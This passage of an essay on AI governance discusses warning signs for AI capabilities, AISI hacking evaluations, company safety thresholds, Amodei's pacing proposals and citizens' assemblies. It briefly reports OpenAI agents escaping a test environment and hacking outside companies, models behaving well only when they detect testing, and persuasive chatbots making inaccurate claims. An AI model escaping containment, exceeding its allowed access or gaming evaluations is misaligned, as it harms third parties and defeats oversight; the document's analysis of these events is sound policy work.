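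- Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence worked better than any other strategy, and better than a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible by 2.3 points.

Many of these factual claims were wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination would shift opinions by 15.9 points and that about 30% of its factual claims would be inaccurate.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested how well chatbots persuade voters in real elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and found larger effects than video adverts typically have (*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). Bailey and Torres report that about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her (*AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, 2025).

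Cremer and Whittlestone therefore identified the right area four years early, though their sample canary, sentiment analysis, looks less useful. Neither team tested it directly, but supplying a lot of information mattered far more than adapting to the listener, so a regulator who concentrated on sentiment analysis would probably have monitored the wrong research.

They were also partly right about the bottleneck. Hackenburg and colleagues still see getting people to keep talking as the main obstacle outside experiments, but for a different reason, which is that many people do not want to discuss politics at length with anyone. Talking to a machine did not drive their participants away, since they stayed for seven turns on average when they needed only two to get paid. The voters in the election experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), and the effect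 on a real campaign remains unclear.

### How much time a warning gives

A canary is useful for public debate only if enough time passes between the warning and the event. Cremer and Whittlestone admit that they assume such a gap, and that progress after a canary could sometimes be very rapid.

Hacking is a good test of the assumption. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, builds simulated computer networks and has AI models try to break into them. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended company network, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The attack has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. The model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI warned that this did not show whether AI could attack well-defended systems, and planned harder tests.

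The hardest of these, called Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs in November. The median run cost $168. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". AISI says in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the network had better security than the one in April and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt. AISI switched off the models' safeguards for the test, there were no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access, so a real network would probably be harder to break into.

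The warning in April therefore came about seven months before the hardest network fell. That is enough time for a citizens' jury, but probably not for an assembly followed by a new law. Ireland's citizens' assembly began discussing abortion in November 2016, and the referendum took place 18 months later.

Measuring the trend did not solve the problem either. According to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and two new models then exceeded both trends.

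This test is a little unfair to Cremer and Whittlestone, because nobody used a causal graph to choose the small network as a canary. Before April 2025 no model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking exercises, which test single skills. Treating the first success on those as the canary would have given up to 19 months, about as long as the Irish process took. But success on isolated exercises was a much less certain sign that AI would soon take over whole networks. Organisers who want more time usually have to accept more false alarms.

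### False alarms, wrong maps and faster research

Cremer and Whittlestone prefer false alarms to missed warnings, so they suggest a low bar for what counts as a canary. This makes sense for monitoring, where a false alarm wastes a few researchers' time, but less sense for public assessments. They justify canaries partly by the scarcity of public attention, and each false alarm uses up some of that attention. People who give up several weekends to discuss a danger that never arrives may not take part again. It would help to keep the low bar for expert monitoring and set a higher one for calling in the public, although this would leave less time for debate.

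Cremer and Whittlestone also worry that a wrong map could direct attention to the wrong research, but they argue that governments would otherwise ignore the future or rely on individual scholars' guesses, which are likely to be wrong more often than a structured group's. That is plausible, but AISI has since shown that governments can also test the models directly. Tests measure what a model can do today, and a map could still help decide what to test next.

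Finally, a map of which advances unlock others is also a research plan, so publishing it could speed up the progress it is meant to give people time to discuss. Cremer and Whittlestone urge caution but expect the benefits to outweigh this risk. The problem applies to their own milestones, which came from *Deep Limitations?*, where Cremer offered experts' disagreements as a research agenda for advancing AI. Her list probably did little to speed up progress, given how much companies achieved by scaling. A more accurate map would be a better warning system but also more useful to the companies.

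### Who hears the alarm

AI companies now have their own warning signs. Their safety frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger protections. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. This threshold is much easier to test than variable binding.

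A canary should warn of danger before it arrives, but a model at the Critical level is already dangerous. OpenAI also sets the threshold, decides whether a model has crossed it and chooses the response. When it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level, it tested its safeguards and security more heavily. It also trained the model to resist attempts to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking. In the company's tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of such requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also applies stricter rules to accounts it considers high-risk. It later released GPT-6.2 Astra with a Critical rating. These protections seem sensible, but OpenAI did not have to ask the public whether they were enough.

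AISI provides an outside check and said that its results support OpenAI's rating, but its main audience is officials. It describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of AI risks, and the National Cyber Security Centre passes advice on to businesses. AISI also says that the public needs to understand the pace of progress, and it publishes its results. This reduces the knowledge gap between developers and citizens that worried Cremer and Whittlestone, but it does not give citizens a say.

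Thresholds could prompt public debate with a fairly small change. OpenAI's framework has a level below Critical, called "High". A government could commit in advance to convening a citizens' jury when the first model reaches High, to consider what should happen at Critical. The jury would have a measurable trigger and a specific question, and it would meet before the greater danger arrived. If AI keeps advancing at its 2026 pace, the jury might have only a few months to report.

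## The case for expert-led governance and the points in dispute

Many people who work on AI would say that a jury with a few months to report is too slow to be useful. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello while an army cuts down his forest. Amodei points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI could hardly program four years earlier and now writes most of the leading AI companies' software.

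### Why leave it to experts

Speed is one reason to rely on experts, and the difficulty of the questions is another. Someone who decides whether a new model is safe to train has to interpret its test results and judge whether it behaved well only because it detected that it was being tested. Specialists disagree about this, and a member of the public who has studied the subject for two weekends may side with whichever specialist explains things best.

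Some of the evidence is also dangerous. Evaluators testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon have to examine the help it gives, and no government will show that material to a hundred randomly chosen people.

Even supporters of citizens' assemblies accept much of this. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, would not ask an assembly to diagnose a technical incident, because the work is urgent and specialised and may involve hazardous information. Xiyue would have assemblies decide how much risk society should accept, set limits on emergency powers in advance, and review afterwards whether officials kept to them. This deals with most of the secrecy problem, since people can decide what chance of a biological attack is tolerable without seeing instructions for carrying one out. AI may produce several emergencies that nobody foresaw,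 and the approach works less well for those.

Another objection is that democracies already control experts through governments that voters can remove, whereas voters cannot remove an assembly. Amodei has written that AI needs "to be governed by legitimate democratic processes". Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, replies that no one voted for the attempt to build machines that replace people. Lovely has a point, because elections give the public little control over a training run until a law lets the government stop it. But that is a reason to pass such a law, which a legislature can do without an assembly. Cremer and Kemp's plan partly meets the objection about mandates, since a wider pool of citizens would have to approve what an assembly proposed.

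AI also affects people in every country, and no national assembly can speak for them all. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI wants to make global citizen deliberation central to international AI governance. Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, go further in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026). They propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments.

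Their argument is about trust between rivals. They think the AI race resembles what game theorists call a stag hunt, in which everyone does best by cooperating but nobody wants to be the only one who does. Suppose your payoffs are:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You slow down | 4 | 0 |
| You race | 3 | 2 |

If your rival slows down with probability *p*, you can expect 4*p* from slowing down and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p* from racing. Slowing down is better when *p* is above two thirds, so countries that trusted each other enough would both slow down without a world government to force them. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and each side would race whatever it expected the other to do.

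Landemore and Tang say that trust requires verification and a witness all sides believe. Evaluators who work for the companies and apply the companies' own thresholds will not reassure a rival government. That seems right, but it is less clear that an assembly would do so. Its members could not inspect a data centre themselves, and Washington would probably doubt the independence of members who live in China. An assembly might make an agreed pace more legitimate, but the trust would have to come mainly from the inspectors. And if a government values a lead in AI more than shared safety, it is in a prisoner's dilemma, where trust does not help.

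Longtermists add that future people, who have the most at stake, cannot vote. A selfish public could therefore accept risks that would be terrible for its descendants. Someone who has 40 years left to live, expects advanced AI to double that, and cares only about their own lifespan would accept any chance below 50% that AI kills them immediately. But if future people count, using the low-end figure of 10¹⁶ that Cremer and Kemp cite, even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means an expected loss of ten billion lives, more than everyone alive today.

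This is a good argument against leaving everything to today's voters, but not for leaving it to experts or the people who run companies, who are also alive today and may profit from AI.

### What Amodei proposes

In 2021 Cremer and Kemp complained that the field dismissed the idea of slowing technology down. Five years later, the heads of leading AI companies were advocating it. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then said companies might have to pace AI to give society time to "harden". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that employees of the leading labs also asked the US government in July to help build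 tools for a slowdown, in case one became necessary. Amodei called for slower progress in September, and Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still thinks that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023, when an open letter called for a pause. He asks what anyone would have done with the extra time, since the models were too weak to teach researchers much about making powerful AI safe. Cremer and Kemp could answer that people would have used it to debate whether they wanted the technology. Amodei writes that "society must have a say in how this technology is used" and that pacing would leave more time for public deliberation. But he treats this as an added benefit of a slowdown meant mainly for technical safety work. He is also discussing how people use AI, which is a narrower question than whether companies should build it.

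At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes the main provisions:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
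- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models.
- Independent evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees.
- A company could not use a much more capable model to improve later ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend this wait substantially.
- The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public, following a defined administrative process.

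Amodei rejects a pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

The five principles do not include public deliberation, though the public would hear about serious incidents and could elect different legislators. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes two further protections: states could pass stricter laws in most areas, and complying with the federal law would not shield a company from lawsuits. These are real powers, but people can usually sue only after someone has harmed them.

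The gap matters most where officials must decide which risks are "unacceptable". Lifland supports giving the government this power because he trusts companies less, but he expects contested judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is immature. Where the science cannot settle a question, officials will have to rely on their own values or those of the most effective lobbyists. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already objected to letting the industry regulate itself, noting that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei's November plan partly answers this objection by giving government the final say, but it does not specify whose idea of acceptable risk officials should use.

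The second International AI Safety Report, from February 2026, is a broader expert-led effort. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led more than 100 experts in writing it, and more than 30 countries and international organisations backed it. This partly meets Cremer and Kemp's call for a wider range of researchers. The experts also summarise the evidence without recommending particular policies, which is close to the separation of risk science from ethics that the two want.

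But no public body addresses the ethical half. The experts describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may adopt useless rules if they act early, or act too late if they wait for proof. How much proof to demand depends on which mistake someone would rather risk, and a panel of scientists has no special authority on that choice. A citizens' assembly could start from the experts' report, but the process does not include one.

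### Can citizens judge AI questions well?

Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran an early test of AI-mediated deliberation in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Small groups in Britain discussed divisive policy questions. Each member wrote an opinion, and a language model drafted statements that the whole group might endorse. The members criticised the leading draft and the model revised it. Across experiments with 5,734 participants in total, people preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups ended up less divided. The human mediators were not professionals, which made them easier to outperform. The study also measured agreement, which does not show that a group's conclusions are correct, and the questions were not about how to govern AI.

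More recent trials have dealt with AI itself. In November 2025, 503 people from the United States and India discussed AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for their users. They read briefing material that outside organisations had checked for balance, questioned experts and talked in small groups. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical and financial ones, but were open to this if users had safeguards such as approving each final action. These views are sensible, though a thoughtful person might have reached them without deliberating.

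Control groups help show what deliberation adds. If support for a rule rises by ten points among participants and by three among similar people who only answer the questionnaires, deliberation probably accounts for about seven. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 trial on Colorado's law about algorithms that make decisions on jobs, housing and health care. It had 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. A 2026 trial on AI wearables, with 319 Americans, also had a control group (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026). This design can show that deliberation changed people's minds, but not that it improved their judgement.

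The organisers also decide which options participants can choose from. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that people in a deliberative poll debate a fixed set of options, and that the result shows what a better-informed public might think, which can differ from what the public actually thinks.

Citizens' assemblies give their members more freedom to write proposals, but they are small, and few of the people invited take part. In Switzerland, the EPFL AI Center started with 7,000 random addresses in the French-speaking regions, surveyed 734 residents and chose 40 of those who were interested. They produced 20 proposals, centred on privacy, transparency and human control, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*. In the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, 376 of 5,000 people applied to join an assembly on AI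 in public services, and 78 took part, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' assembly recommends care chatbot*. The organisers matched the members to the population on age, education and other traits, but they could not correct for the members' greater willingness to spend eight days on AI policy. Even a random sample of 40 has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so a 60% vote in an assembly of that size is weak evidence of majority support among the public.

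The trials suggest that ordinary people can discuss AI sensibly with enough time and good information. Most of the trials concerned everyday uses, such as chatbots and hiring software, but Cremer wants the public to judge much harder questions. A better test would be to give an assembly and a panel of specialists the same question, such as what evidence a company should need before it trains a model that could automate AI research. Reviewers who did not know which group wrote which answer could then check both for factual errors and ignored trade-offs. The two groups might still disagree about how much risk to accept, which reviewers could not mark as right or wrong.

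### Is the public more cautious than experts?

In the United States, the public is much more pessimistic about AI than experts are. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024 and published the results in April 2025. Only 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 56% of the experts. About half of the public (51%) but only 15% of the experts felt more concerned than excited about AI. Similar shares of both groups, 58% of the public and 56% of the experts, worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI.

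In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults and found that 64% wanted superhuman AI either never built or not built until it was proven safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for such limits, and "proven safe" is easy to agree with when the question mentions no downside to waiting. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, writes that popular demand for AI regulation surged in 2026, but that polls indicate only broadly how people would judge particular proposals.

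Experts are more worried about catastrophe than Pew's figures might suggest. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 38% and 51%, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Experts also disagree widely about what to do. Lifland, a forecaster, wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown. Anthropic has promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to improve later ones. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds this so inadequate that he is almost speechless. He had earlier compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down is not enough and the driver has to stop.

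The public is probably more cautious than the average AI expert about AI in general, but there is much less evidence about extinction risks. A government that wanted more caution could also get it by choosing different experts. Cremer and Kemp's fail-safe argument depends on citizens refusing dangerous projects even when that means giving up benefits, and general worry about AI doesn't show that they would. Researchers could test this by asking citizens and experts what risk of disaster they would accept to get a cancer cure five years sooner, then asking again after deliberation. Results from the Stanford forum hint that deliberation might narrow the gap, since participants accepted riskier uses of AI once those uses had safeguards.

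### Can deliberation be fast enough, and does anyone have to listen?

The EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master* describes the Swiss assembly, which met over two weekends. The German one met on eight days between 17 April and 23 June 2026, a span of 67 days. An assembly could therefore do its work within Amodei's 60 to 90 days if the organisers had already recruited the members and prepared the evidence. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a 2026 proposal for a standing UK assembly on AI, which would remove much of the delay caused by recruitment and preparation.

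AI mediators like Tessler's might save more time, although people may not want them. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 Germans and found an "AI penalty", meaning that people were less willing to join a deliberation run by AI and expected it to be worse.

Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait applied to every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. That would not leave time to pass a law after an assembly reached its verdict, so any law giving the verdict force would have to be passed before the assembly met. Amodei's plan already lets an agency extend the wait, so that law could require the agency to hear the assembly and give public reasons before letting the wait end.

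So far, the people who commission public assemblies and consultations on AI have usually kept the right to ignore the results. In Snohomish County, Washington, an assembly on the use of AI in local government presented its report to the county council on 8 July 2026, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. California opened an online consultation on AI to every resident, and the results will "help guide" policy, according to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), a reprint of the governor's announcement. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists the views of the 503 participants in the Stanford forum but names no product or policy that Meta changed as a result. If Meta made changes without announcing them, the participants cannot tell whether they had any influence.

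Anthropic's use of public input is easier to trace. In 2023 it ran a consultation with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. According to Tech Policy Press, 1,000 people helped draft a constitution of principles for AI. Participants voted on one another's suggestions, and Anthropic turned the popular ones into a list that overlapped with its own by about half. It trained an experimental model on the public's list, which showed less social bias than a comparable model trained on the company's list and was about as capable. In March 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the exercise, about respect for people with disabilities, to the constitution of its product, Claude. In January 2026 it replaced that constitution with a much longer document, written mainly by its own staff.

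The consultation therefore had a small effect, and Anthropic chose how large it would be. Governments can also decide how much effect a consultation has, even after making a public promise. President Macron said he would pass on the proposals of France's climate convention "without filter", but he rejected some and his government weakened others. The convention's members later graded the government's treatment of their proposals, giving it an average of 3.3 out of 10.
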